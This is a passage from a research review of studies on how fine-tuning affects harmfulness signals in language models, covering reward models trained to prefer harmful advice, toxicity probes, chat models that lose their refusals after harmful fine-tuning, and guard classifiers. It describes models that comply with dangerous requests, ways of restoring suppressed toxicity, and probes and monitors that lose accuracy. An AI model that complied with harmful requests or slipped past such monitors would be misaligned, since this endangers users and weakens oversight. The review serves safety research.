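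The exception is Qwen after financial training, which reached 51.0%. Puri and Prakash describe this as an outright inversion, but the interval for the share, 47.5% to 54.5%, includes 50%. The average margin is slightly positive, at +0.2, with an interval of about 0.1 to 0.3. Because the two measures disagree, the result is borderline at most.

The averages combine very different results for individual questions. On a question from a user who has had enough of her husband, the harmful reply won in 69–100% of pairs across the four runs. On a question about making money quickly, it won in 68% and 98% of pairs in the financial-training runs. On a question about which historical figures to invite to dinner, it never won in more than 13%. The first two questions are requests for advice, like everything in the training data.

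This fits what Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found for the answers that models write, in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They crossed three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advising, tutoring, critique and summarising), fine-tuned a model on harmful examples from each combination and tested it on all twelve. Misalignment spread easily between subjects within the same task, but less easily between tasks. By that standard, the seven new subjects in the advice test are fairly close to the training data. The reward models probably learned a preference for harmful advice that extends beyond medicine and finance but not to harm in general.

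*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a standard benchmark for reward models, gives further evidence of that limit. It contains 1,865 prompts in six areas. In most areas, including safety, the reward model must score the one good response above three others, so guessing yields 25%. Each of the 450 safety items has one response that declines a request and three that comply.

| Reward model | Safety before | Safety after, financial | Safety after, medical | Overall before | Overall after, financial | Overall after, medical |
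|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 96.3% | 89.8% | 85.3% | 83.8% | 79.0% | 78.5% |
| Qwen | 94.0% | 82.2% | 81.8% | 77.9% | 74.8% | 74.4% |

The Llama model lost 6.6 and 11.0 points on safety, and the Qwen model lost 11.8 and 12.2. The resulting scores are far from a reversal, because a model that preferred compliance with dangerous requests would score below 25%, and perhaps close to zero. Safety was not always the area with the largest loss, since the Llama model trained on financial advice lost 9.7 points on following precise instructions. Both reversed Llama models still had a higher overall score than the unmodified Qwen reward model, so a developer choosing by overall score would have picked a model that prefers bad advice.

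The result was mild for two reasons. First, declining a dangerous request and giving sound answers to an ordinary one are different skills, and the harmful training concerned only the second. Second, accuracy depends only on which response scores highest, not on the size of the lead. On these same items, fine-tuning had narrowed the spread of the Llama model's rewards by a factor of three to six, both in the harmful models and in the politeness control. Inspecting the raw rewards would therefore have revealed a change, but the narrower spread alone could not have identified the harmful models.

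Developers download open reward models and use them to train chat models, so a reversed reward model could in principle pass its preference for harmful advice on to a chat model. This is an inference, because Puri and Prakash did not train a language model with their reversed reward model.

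## Toxicity: models fine-tuned on toxic text or to avoid it

Toxic language should be the easiest place to test for a reversal. One could write an insulting and a civil continuation of the same prompt and compare their likelihoods before and after SFT on toxic text. Nobody seems to have published that measurement, so it is still unknown whether SFT can reverse a model's preference between toxic and civil text. In the closest experiments, fine-tuning against toxicity widened the likelihood gap in favour of civil text, and a probe kept ranking toxic replies above civil ones in a model that SFT had made more toxic.

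### Likelihood gaps that widened

Papers on toxicity usually report perplexity, which is the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token, so likely text has low perplexity. The likelihood margin between a toxic and a civil set of texts is therefore the log of the civil perplexity minus the log of the toxic perplexity.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) came closest to testing SFT in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 medium, a small early OpenAI model, on non-toxic online comments. Perplexity rose on both toxic and civil tweets, but more on the toxic ones, so the margin moved towards civil text. However, the toxic and civil tweets were unrelated, and perplexity also rose unusually sharply on harmless tweets that used African-American English or mentioned minorities. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the training labels,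 because annotators too often mark such text as toxic. Dialect and topic may therefore explain some of the apparent change in the toxicity margin.

Klein and Nabi (2024), in *Contrastive Perplexity for Controlled Generation*, report perplexities for Mistral-7B before and after training, though they did not use SFT. They used a language model to write civil and toxic paraphrases of the same sentences. Training then pulled the perplexities of the civil paraphrases towards their average and pushed those of the toxic ones away from it. On validation text, perplexity rose from 3.03 to 3.59 for civil sentences and from 5.04 to 7.94 for toxic ones. The margin (log perplexity of civil text minus that of toxic text) therefore went from about −0.51 to −0.79, so the signal kept its sign and got stronger.

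Their loss doesn't guarantee that outcome, because it depends only on the distance between a toxic paraphrase's perplexity and the civil average, not on which is higher. Training therefore pushes a toxic sentence's likelihood further from the civil average in whichever direction it already differs, so a toxic sentence that starts out more likely than the average becomes even more likely. The method worked on average because Mistral already assigned lower probability to toxic text.

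In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) built 24,576 pairs of continuations, one civil and one toxic, using Wikipedia sentences as prompts. GPT-2 wrote each civil continuation by always choosing its most likely next token, and wrote the toxic one while a toxicity classifier steered it. This almost guarantees a negative margin before fine-tuning, because the civil text consists of the tokens most likely under GPT-2.

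Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-based Preference Optimization*, used these pairs to train GPT-2 small with their method, REPO. Perplexity rose from 18.1 to 70.8 on the toxic continuations and hardly changed on the civil ones. The log-probability of the toxic text therefore fell by about 1.36 per token, and the margin must have fallen by about the same amount. This is the best paired evidence for toxicity, and it shows that the model's preference for civil text grew stronger.

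For comparison, they fine-tuned the model on the civil continuations alone, which is ordinary SFT. They report how toxic that model's outputs were and how well it predicted Wikipedia text, but not the probability it assigned to the toxic continuations. Scoring the pairs before and after that run would have provided the missing measurement for SFT on civil text, and doing the same for a second run on the toxic continuations would have provided it for toxic text.

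Scoring only toxic text would not show whether a model has come to prefer it over civil text, because supervised fine-tuning can make both more likely. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that both likelihoods can rise for aligned and misaligned answers, which are a different contrast from toxic and civil text. In every run, fine-tuning raised the total log-probability of the aligned answers by 62 to 84, so the preference could shift towards the misaligned answers only if theirs rose even more.

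### SFT on toxic comments left the probe's ordering intact

The most direct experiment on the activations is in Wehner and Fritz's *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025). They fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, a model with about a billion parameters and no safety training, for one pass over 10,000 comments labelled as toxic from Civil Comments, a collection of online discussions. They then asked the model to respond to 100 other toxic comments and had a separate classifier judge the responses. The share of toxic responses rose from 22% to 38%. Because there were so few prompts, the 95% interval for the increase is wide, from roughly 3 to 29 percentage points.

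Before the fine-tuning, they fitted each probe on 500 responses, using layer 20 activations averaged over the tokens of each response. They then applied these frozen probes to the fine-tuned model and also fitted new ones. The table gives the AUROCs, along with those from two SFT runs that penalised the model for high probe scores and from three DPO runs.

| Training | Toxic responses | Frozen probes, training set | Frozen probes, held out | Refitted probes |
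|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on toxic comments | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| SFT with one probe as penalty | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| SFT with ten probes as penalty | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

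The "training set" probes were used in the penalty or to choose the pairs, except in plain SFT, where they were used only for measurement. The held-out probes were not used in training.

Plain supervised fine-tuning made the model more likely to write toxic replies, but a frozen probe still ranked a toxic response above a non-toxic one about 96% of the time. The model's activations therefore still distinguished the two in much the same way as before, which rules out both a reversal and a collapse of this signal.

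The penalised runs are a harder test. Their loss was

L = L_SFT + λ · p(toxic | a)

where p is the frozen probe's estimate that the training text is toxic, given its average activation a. All the training text was toxic, so the penalty pushed the scores of toxic text down while nothing directly held the scores of civil text in place. If fine-tuning could easily put toxic text below civil text on a frozen probe, it should have happened here. The AUROC was still 0.942 for the probe that the model had trained against.

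Wehner and Fritz believe that the scores of toxic and non-toxic responses fell together and kept their order, which would be a threshold shift. This is plausible, but the AUROCs can't confirm it because they would be the same if no scores had moved. Average scores for each class, before and after training, would show whether the scores fell. A threshold shift can't explain any loss of AUROC in these runs.

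The penalty had little effect on how toxic the outputs were. The toxic share fell from 38% to 35%, which is well within the noise for 100 prompts. With ten probes used in turn, raising λ from 1 to 1,000 lowered the share only from 37% to 34%.

The same experiment shows an apparent likelihood reversal, but without civil comments for comparison, we can't tell whether it has anything to do with toxicity. Perplexity on toxic comments was about 39 before training and 33.3 after plain SFT. On Wikipedia text it was 34.2 after SFT and about 37 throughout the DPO runs, so it was probably near 37 at the start too. With Wikipedia as the benign text, the margin goes from about −0.05 to +0.03. SFT on polite comments might have had the same effect, because the model was learning how people write comments.

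### DPO weakened the probes in one run

For the DPO runs, the model wrote five responses to each prompt. Either an outside toxicity classifier or the probes then selected the least toxic as the preferred reply and the most toxic as the dispreferred one. DPO with the classifier reduced toxic responses the most, from 23% to 11%, but produced the lowest AUROCs, 0.866 for held-out frozen probes and 0.770 for refitted ones. When the probes selected the pairs, the AUROCs stayed above 0.92.

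Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on pairs chosen by a probe encourages the model to preserve the features that the probe uses. There are also simpler possible explanations. The classifier that chose the pairs also supplied the labels used to calculate the AUROC. A model trained against that classifier may have learned to write replies that the classifier mislabels, and wrong labels lower the AUROC even if the activations are as informative as before. The probes also scored responses that the model wrote after training, so the texts differed from those scored before training. The few toxic replies that remained after DPO may have been borderline cases that are hard for any probe to classify.

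It is also odd that the refitted probes did worse than the frozen ones, since a new probe can adapt to whatever the training changed. Part of the reason may be a shortage of toxic examples, since 500 responses at a toxicity rate of 11% contain only about 55, half as many as the original probes had. If the AUROCs come from the 100 test prompts, they rest on about 11 toxic replies, and the 95% interval around the 0.770 is roughly 0.60 to 0.94. The difference from the run with ten probes (0.992) would still exceed the noise, but the held-out probes' scores of 0.866 and 0.938 would be too close to tell apart.

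These results come from one training run per method. The classifier-based run probably weakened the signal, but every AUROC stayed clearly above 0.5, so none of the DPO runs reversed it.

### What DPO leaves inside the model

Research on individual neurons gives some idea of how a model can become less toxic without losing the distinction. Each layer of a language model contains a block with thousands of neurons. Neuron i compares the current activation x with a fixed list of numbers, its key vector k, and fires with strength

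mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x)

where σ here is the neuron's activation function, which keeps large positive inputs and brings most negative ones close to zero. The neuron then adds mᵢ times a second fixed list, its value vector vᵢ, to the activation. Some value vectors make particular words more likely.

Lee and colleagues trained a toxicity probe with 94% accuracy on GPT-2 medium, then looked for value vectors that point in a similar direction to the probe. Many of these vectors promoted swear words and insults. DPO on 24,576 preference pairs lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. The toxic value vectors barely changed, keeping a cosine similarity above 0.99 to their old values, but their neurons fired less strongly. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had added up to an offset that moved the activations away from those neurons' key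 vectors.

Multiplying the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten in the detoxified model raised its toxicity score back to 0.458, about where it had started. This confirmed that DPO had bypassed the toxic vectors and left them available.

One would expect a threshold shift to produce a shared offset. But Lee and colleagues measured the offset on prompts that elicit toxic text, and in a threshold shift civil text must move with it. Their result shows that the mechanism for writing toxic text survived, but not whether a frozen probe would have kept its accuracy.

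Bypassing the toxic neurons also explains only a small part of DPO's effect on toxicity. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, 2024) reports tests in which each original model ran with selected neurons set to their average strength after DPO. Setting the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity this way reproduced 23.9% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3.1% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. The original account was based on GPT-2 medium, the model it fits best of these four.

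The seven-neuron experiment is consistent with this. Amplifying a toxic neuron tenfold can make a model toxic even if DPO reduced the model's toxicity mainly through changes other than suppressing that neuron.

According to Yang and colleagues, DPO slightly changes the activations of nearly all neurons. Between 52% and 58% of them end up pushing less in the toxic direction and the rest push more, for a net reduction. They sorted the neurons that push less into four groups, by whether the neuron's value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO. Setting all four groups to their post-DPO activations reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and produced 85% and 94% of its effect in Llama and Gemma. These results are less impressive given that the groups leave out the neurons that DPO moved in the toxic direction,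 but they do show that the change is spread across the network.

*Aligned Probing* (Waldis, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence of weakening as well. It fitted probes to more than 20 models and measured how closely the predicted toxicity of a text matched its actual score. After DPO against toxicity, the activations held much less information about toxicity, with most of the loss in the upper layers. The loss wasn't specific to toxicity, since it extended to properties such as input length. Because the study refitted the probes for each model, it could not have detected a reversal.

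Fine-tuning can make output less toxic without such a loss. In the same study, instruction-tuned models (those fine-tuned to follow requests) wrote less toxic text than their pretrained versions. Their activations held more information about the toxicity of the prompt, but less about the toxicity of their own output. Across models, those with more information about the prompt's toxicity tended to write less toxic text in response to toxic prompts, with a correlation of up to −0.89. This agrees with the pretraining experiment by Li and colleagues, in which exposure to abusive text made toxicity easier to detect and remove.

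### Erasing the distinction on purpose

REPO tries to remove the information separating toxic from civil text that DPO leaves in the model. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues attach a small discriminator network to the model's last layer and train it to classify each token as part of a toxic or a civil continuation. At the same time, they train the language model to make the discriminator fail. A second term in the loss keeps the model's next-token probabilities on civil text close to those of the original model, which prevents it from defeating the discriminator by turning all its activations into noise.

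A model computes its next-token probabilities from the last layer's activations. If those activations are the same partway through an insult as partway through the civil continuation, the probabilities are also the same, so the model has no particular tendency to continue the insult.

Complete success would mean that the toxicity signal collapsed at that layer. Yet in the same model the likelihood margin grew by more than 1.3 per token, so its likelihoods separated toxic from civil text better than before. Fine-tuning can evidently erase the distinction from the activations while strengthening the model's preference against toxic text.

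Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues did not fit a new probe to the trained model, so it is uncertain whether REPO achieved the collapse. Instead, they tried to bring the toxicity back. The table shows average toxicity scores for GPT-2 medium on the prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. The original model scored 0.513 on these prompts.

| Attempt to restore toxicity | After REPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
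| None | 0.206 | 0.224 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 toxic examples | 0.294 | 0.357 |
| Adversarial text added to the prompt | 0.208 | 0.660 |
| Removing the direction that training added | 0.308 | 0.315 |

REPO withstood the adversarial text almost completely, while the DPO model became more toxic than the original. REPO had no advantage against the last attack, in which the researchers calculated the average difference between the original and detoxified models' activations on toxic text, then removed this direction while the model was generating text. In GPT-2, this raised toxicity by 0.102 after REPO and 0.091 after DPO. Much of REPO's effect on GPT-2, like DPO's, was apparently an offset that someone with access to the activations can remove. In Gemma-2B, the same attack raised toxicity by only 0.002 after REPO and 0.004 after DPO, so the two methods performed about equally there too.

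### When harmless training data made outputs more toxic

SFT on harmless text usually makes models less toxic. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) compared four Llama and Gemma models with their developers' instruction-tuned versions, and the tuned version wrote less toxic text in every case. The SFT comparison run in the REPO study also reduced toxicity slightly, from 0.512 to 0.445, but the model became much worse at predicting Wikipedia text.

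There are exceptions. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned Mistral and Llama chat models on Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers with no harmful purpose. In Mistral, the average and maximum toxicity of answers to harmful prompts went up. The average stayed fairly low, at around 0.3, but some answers were extremely toxic. These figures leave out refusals, so the average could have risen simply because the fine-tuned model answered worse prompts that it used to refuse.

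The increase was much larger in one of Klein and Nabi's comparison runs, where fine-tuning Mistral-7B on the civil paraphrases alone raised the share of toxic outputs from 33.1% to 65.1%. In the test, the model had to continue toxic and racist statements. Its continuations were much more similar to the prompts after training (0.77, up from 0.48), and Klein and Nabi attribute the extra toxicity to this repetition. In the opposite run, they only trained the model to avoid the toxic paraphrases, and it produced no toxic outputs because it wrote only strings of single characters.

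From the outputs alone, the jump to 65.1% could be mistaken for a learned preference for toxic text. A likelihood margin on the same prompts might have shown the same apparent preference, because a model that repeats its prompt gives a high likelihood to any continuation that resembles it. Testing the model on civil prompts as well would distinguish repetition from preference, since a model that only repeats its prompt would respond to those politely.

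## Chat models that lose their refusals after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a chat model on a small set of harmful examples can make it answer dangerous requests that it used to refuse. The six models tested in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* each refused at least 91% of harmful requests before this training and at most 6% after it. Most measurements suggest that the models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones but complied anyway. Their preference switched from refusing to complying, while their activations continued to separate the two kinds of request.

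### From "I can't" to "Sure"

Refusals and compliant answers usually differ from the first word, so researchers can measure the preference between them before the model has written anything. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, compare the words "I", as in "I can't help with that", and "Sure". A language model gives each token a raw score z, called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. The total cancels when we compare two words:

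z(Sure) − z(I) = log P(Sure | x) − log P(I | x)

This is a likelihood margin for a single token, with "Sure" on the harmful side. A negative value means the model leans towards refusing. The measure is crude, because "I" can also begin a compliant answer such as "I can help with that". But the logit for "Sure" rose considerably even when the harmful training answers began with "I can help".

Hu and colleagues used this margin to filter training data. They estimated how far a training step on each example would shift the margin towards "Sure", and dropped the examples with the largest effect. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 4% of harmful requests before fine-tuning. It complied with 98% after training on a mixture of dialogue summaries and harmful answers, but with only 1% when they filtered the mixture first. This fits the idea that the opening preference matters for refusal, but any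 filter that caught the harmful answers would have helped.

In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five chat models on general harmful examples and computed the combined probability of 22 refusal openings on 48 harmful coding requests. This probability ranged from 0.52 to 0.92 in the original models and from 0.03 to 0.07 after fine-tuning. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it fell from 0.86 to 0.05.

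Whether this is a reversal depends on the starting point. If we take 0.5 as neutral, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B shows a measured reversal, because its 95% intervals lie above 0.75 before the training and below 0.12 after it. The model that started at 0.52 may have had no clear preference to reverse.

A fine-tuned model can also keep its preference for opening with a refusal but then write harmful content. In another run, Tian and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on harmful coding answers and tested it on 110 harmful requests. The probability of a refusal opening was still above 0.6 for 100 of them, but in 83 cases the model began with a refusal and then wrote harmful content. They measured only the opening, and a margin computed over whole replies might have shown a reversal later in the reply.

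Tests of the SafeHold defence give a sense of how much the reply matters beyond its first token. SafeHold adds two terms to the usual loss, both computed on eight fixed harmful requests. One keeps the probabilities for the first token close to the original model's, and the other trains the model to write a complete refusal. Across three sets of harmful coding requests, the models complied with an average of 95% of requests without protection, 72% with the first-token term alone, 43% with the complete-refusal term alone and 23% with both.

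### Is lost refusal a reversed harm signal?

A model that had simply become more compliant would also lose its preference for refusing harmful requests. To tell whether refusal still depends on harm, we also need to know how the model responds to harmless requests.

Tian and colleagues report that their models fully refused 4.3% of the harmless questions in XSTest before harmful fine-tuning and 59.0% after it. The fine-tuned models also complied with 95% of the harmful coding requests. Taken at face value, refusal had reversed as a signal of harm, because the models now refused harmless questions more often than harmful requests.

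This is open to doubt because the harmful requests were about code and the harmless ones mostly were not, so a difference between topics could look like a reversal. Tian and colleagues don't explain the increase. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* found that refusals on the same harmless questions fell instead, from 3.5% to zero, in three of its models. Most of these results are therefore more safely read as a general rise in compliance, and the 59.0% figure needs an independent check.

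### Frozen probes kept the order and lost the cut-off

The best test of recognition comes from *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. The researchers fitted logistic probes at four depths in each original model, using its activations at the last prompt token for 200 harmful and 200 benign prompts from one collection. They then removed the models' refusals by fine-tuning and applied the frozen probes to the same prompts.

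| Classifier | Models | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | Llama-3.1-8B after different amounts of harmful training | 0.892–0.997 |
| Frozen probe | Six chat models after the most harmful training | 0.750–0.995 |
| Words of the prompt only | None | 0.834–0.846 |
| Newly fitted probe | Three base models with no safety training | 0.907–0.944 |
| Newly fitted probe | Chat versions of those base models, before harmful training | 0.946–0.976 |

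The lowest frozen-probe score, 0.750, is far above 0.5, so the signal neither reversed nor collapsed. These scores are somewhat inflated because the probes were trained on the same prompts. This probably explains why some scores exceed the original Llama model's cross-validated 0.958–0.973, and it is consistent with the lower scores on new prompts, which went down to 0.824.

The cut-offs were much less reliable. In 49 of the 72 measurements on the six models, the frozen probe's accuracy at its original cut-off was 0.60 or lower, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Accuracy tended to fall more when the scores had moved further, with a rank correlation of −0.80.

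The scores often moved towards the benign side. On a mixture of 200 harmful and 100 benign prompts, several probes had an accuracy of 0.33–0.34, which is what a classifier would get by labelling every prompt benign. This is the threshold shift described earlier. Choosing a new cut-off from benign prompts alone improved most of the probes but made a few worse, with accuracies between 0.45 and 0.97.

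According to the study, the high AUROCs should be interpreted cautiously. The base models had never learned to refuse, yet their activations separated the same prompts nearly as well as those of the chat models. Safety training had raised the AUROC by only 0.026–0.043. A classifier given only the words of the prompts also did quite well, and five of the 72 frozen-probe results were no better than that classifier. Most of the distinction that survives fine-tuning therefore comes from pretraining, and much of it may reflect topic and wording. The frozen probes show that harmful fine-tuning did not invert or erase this distinction, but they can't show that the model still treats a harmful request as something to refuse.

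Tian and colleagues found a similar contrast between activations and behaviour in three models. Late-layer probes separated harmful from benign coding requests with an AUROC above 0.97, but the models complied with 97–98% of one set of harmful requests. Because they fitted new probes to the fine-tuned models, they could rule out a collapse but could not have detected a reversal.

### Where the refusal breaks down

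If the fine-tuned model's activations still separate harmful prompts from benign ones, the fault must lie somewhere between those activations and the reply. To find where, *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* ran the original and fine-tuned models side by side on the same text. At one layer, the researchers replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the original's, both for the prompt and for each new token.

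In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, replacing the fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's at layer 12 restored refusals on at most 5% of harmful prompts. Doing so at layer 15 restored them on 77–91%. The fine-tuned upper layers could therefore still turn the original's activations into a refusal. Activations from a benign prompt had almost no such effect, so disruption from the swap itself does not explain the result.

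The model still lost its refusals when the researchers kept the lower 18 layers fixed during harmful training, so protecting the layers up to 15 is not enough to preserve refusal. The depth at which the swap restored refusals moved to layer 27 or 28. The harmful training had produced the same behaviour in another way, so the location of the damage in one run is little guide to where it must occur.

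### Harmless training data can raise compliance

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data contains no harmful examples. In *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025) trained five chat models on ordinary tasks such as summarising conversations and writing database queries. The share of harmful questions that Mistral 7B answered harmfully rose from 11.7% to as much as 21.3%, and Qwen 7B's rose from 2.4% to as much as 4.7%. The two Llama 2 models hardly changed.

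*DataShield* looks for the cause in the activations of Llama3-8B-Instruct. It uses a harmfulness direction, computed from harmful and harmless prompts, and a compliance direction, the average activation for harmful answers minus the average for refusals of the same requests. After fine-tuning on harmless instructions, the activations for harmful prompts moved far along the compliance direction but only slightly along the harmfulness direction.

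*DataShield* subtracts the harmful average from the harmless one, so the small rise in its harmfulness score means that harmful prompts moved slightly towards the harmless side. In this report's convention, their harm score fell. The compliance scores ended clearly above zero, but crossing zero does not establish a reversal. Zero is not a natural neutral point for a raw projection, because whatever all activations have in common can push every score above or below it.

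The evidence that harmful and harmless prompts stayed separate is a set of two-dimensional plots, with no AUROC reported. The two clusters would look just as separate if they had swapped places. A swap is unlikely because the harmful prompts moved little along the harmfulness direction, but a frozen probe would have tested for one directly.

Another way to look for a reversal is to add the original model's refusal direction to the fine-tuned model and see whether refusals increase. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) did this with a Llama-2 chat model fine-tuned on medical data. Adding the direction reduced the success rate of one automated attack from 31% to 4%. If fine-tuning had reversed the direction's effect, the attack should have become more successful. Results on other tests were less clear, and on one the success rate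 rose from 1.4% to 2.8%. This model had kept most of its refusals, however. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* found that restoring the original refusal direction helped little in a Llama model that had lost nearly all of its refusals through harmful training.

### Why an angle below 90 degrees is not a reversal

Tian and colleagues also measured how far the harmfulness direction had turned, using 48 harmful and 48 benign coding requests. Harmful fine-tuning turned it by an average of 54.4° across their five models. The angle was 69° in Llama-3.1-8B and 72° in Llama-3.2-3B. With SafeHold, the average was 20.4°. The turns after harmful fine-tuning are much larger than the 17° to 35° that Tsatsos found after ordinary fine-tuning, but they are still rotations rather than reversals.

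The old direction still captures a share of the gap equal to the cosine of the angle, which is 58% at 54.4° and 31% at 72°. The cosine is positive below 90°, so harmful requests still score higher on average.

The cosine between two random directions in Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096-dimensional space is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so the angle between them is within about one degree of 90°. Fine-tuning that randomly scrambled the harmfulness direction would therefore tend to turn it by about 90°, which would make the old score useless. A strong reversal would require fine-tuning to shift the direction systematically towards its opposite.

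The 90° rule applies to the difference between averages, but a probe's weights may point in a different direction. Suppose the weights lie 30° to one side of the original difference and fine-tuning turns that difference 72° to the other side. The weights and the new difference are then 102° apart, so the gap between the frozen probe's average scores for harmful and benign prompts has changed sign, even though the difference between averages turned by less than 90°. Only scoring the prompts with the frozen probe can rule this out.

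Probes have separated harmful from benign text better at large angles than the cosine suggests. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) fitted harm classifiers on pretrained models and applied them unchanged to the chat versions. In three model families, the original direction was 17° to 39° from one newly fitted on the chat model, and its AUROC was within 0.010 of the new one's. In Gemma-3 the angle was 73°, but the AUROC fell by only 0.057, to about 0.91. If the scores follow bell curves of equal spread, the separation shrank by roughly a quarter, compared with the 70% or so that the cosine of 73° would predict. The share of harmful prompts caught still fell from 75.1% to 17.5%.

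Some reported "directions" cannot be used to detect a reversal. Yang, Tao and colleagues define the harmful direction as the average activation on harmful prompts, without subtracting the benign average. Suppose the harmful average is (10, 1) before fine-tuning and the benign average is (10, −1). If the two swap places, the difference between them turns by 180°, but the cosine between the old and new harmful averages is still 99/101, or about 0.98, because both classes share a large first component.

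Their measure was still useful for repairing the models. They restored a small share of each fine-tuned model's weights to the original values, choosing weights that would move the harmful average back towards its original position. Across 125 fine-tuned models, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 33.25% to 1.74%. So the shift is related to lost refusals, although some of the benefit may come just from restoring original weights.

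*RefusalGuard* (2026) distinguishes two possible causes of lost refusals. Fine-tuning may move the activations of harmful prompts out of the region associated with refusal, or it may rotate the region itself. The angle between two directions measures only the rotation, which is another reason to report the scores of harmful and benign prompts alongside it.

### Does the model encode harmfulness and refusal separately?

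These results would be easier to explain if harmfulness and refusal had separate directions, because fine-tuning could then alter refusal while leaving the harmfulness signal mostly intact. According to *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Zhao and colleagues claimed in 2025 that the directions are separate. They took the harmfulness direction from the last token of the user's request and the refusal direction from the fixed text between the request and the reply.

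Chua and colleagues found some support for this in prompts that get past a model's refusals without any fine-tuning. At layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B, successful role-playing prompts scored high on harmfulness and low on refusal, while successful prompts that reworded the request scored low on harmfulness and high on refusal. Either signal can therefore be high while the other is low. But the reworded prompts are hard to reconcile with the theory, because the model complied despite a high refusal score, so that score evidently does not determine whether the model will refuse.

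The best evidence against a clean separation comes from the same model. Its harmfulness and refusal directions were closely aligned in the middle layers, most closely around layer 12, and became nearly perpendicular only in late layers. At layer 12, a prompt that scores high on harmfulness will usually also score high on refusal, so the two directions are separate in at most part of the network.

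Part of this alignment may come from the method. Chua and colleagues computed both directions by subtracting the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, at different tokens, so the refusal direction probably contains some information about harm. *DataShield* avoids this problem by comparing complying and refusing answers to the same prompts. It found the harmfulness and compliance directions nearly perpendicular in the middle layers of the closely related Llama3-8B. However, its method may understate the alignment, because harmful answers and refusals differ in wording and content as well as in compliance.

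Training can also change how closely the directions align. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B so that harmful prompts would activate both directions together. The directions became more closely aligned in the trained layers and those after them, and successful attacks fell by a factor of 4.67. This suggests that fine-tuning can strengthen the link between recognition and refusal, and perhaps also weaken it. The frozen-probe results are compatible with considerable overlap between the two directions, as long as fine-tuning can change the reply without reversing the distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

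## Safety classifiers fine-tuned on harmless data

A guard model is a language model trained to label text as harmful or safe. It usually runs alongside a chat model and checks the user's request, the reply or both. A chat model that no longer refuses harmful requests can still do other work, but a guard model's only function is to tell harmful text from safe text.

Guard models are themselves made by fine-tuning. For example, Meta made Llama Guard 3 by fine-tuning its general model Llama-3.1-8B (*ExpGuard*, 2026). According to Microsoft Azure's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, the model outputs "safe" or "unsafe", then lists any categories of harm, and the probability of the first token serves as its score. Further fine-tuning changes the weights that produce this label and score.

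The reward models that came to favour harmful advice had been trained on harmful preferences. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) tested whether a safety classifier can fail after fine-tuning on only harmless data. They fine-tuned Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.0-2B and the open, Mistral-7B-based WildGuard on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They trained with rank-8 LoRA for about 190 steps.

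Fine-tuning a guard on Alpaca is meant to represent a company adapting the guard to its own field. But Alpaca trains a model to answer requests, which a guard isn't supposed to do. A company would more likely use labelled examples from its field, so the experiment is harsher than the situation it represents.

### Two measures that have no sign

To measure how well the activations separate harmful from benign prompts, Hossain and colleagues use a Fisher score:

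F = ‖μ_h − μ_b‖ / (s_h + s_b)

Here μ_h and μ_b are the average activations of the two classes at the last token, and s_h and s_b are each class's average spread around its mean. The score rises when the means move apart or the spreads shrink.

A probe can still work when the Fisher score is low, because the score's denominator includes spread from thousands of irrelevant dimensions that the probe can ignore. For example, two round clouds of points in 4,096 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension, each have a total spread of about 64. If their centres are 6 apart, F is only about 0.05, but the best probe has an AUROC above 0.999.

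Their other main measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the fine-tuned model with the original. For each model, one subtracts the average activation and computes the dot product of the activations for every pair of prompts i and j. This gives a table K for the fine-tuned model and K₀ for the original, and

CKA = Σ K(i,j) · K₀(i,j) / √( Σ K(i,j)² · Σ K₀(i,j)² )

where each sum runs over all pairs. A CKA of 1 means that the prompts have kept the same arrangement relative to one another, apart from rotation and overall scale.

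Neither F nor CKA can detect a reversal. If the harmful and benign averages swap places, the distance between them stays the same, and so does F. Multiplying every centred activation by −1 leaves each dot product unchanged, so CKA stays at 1.

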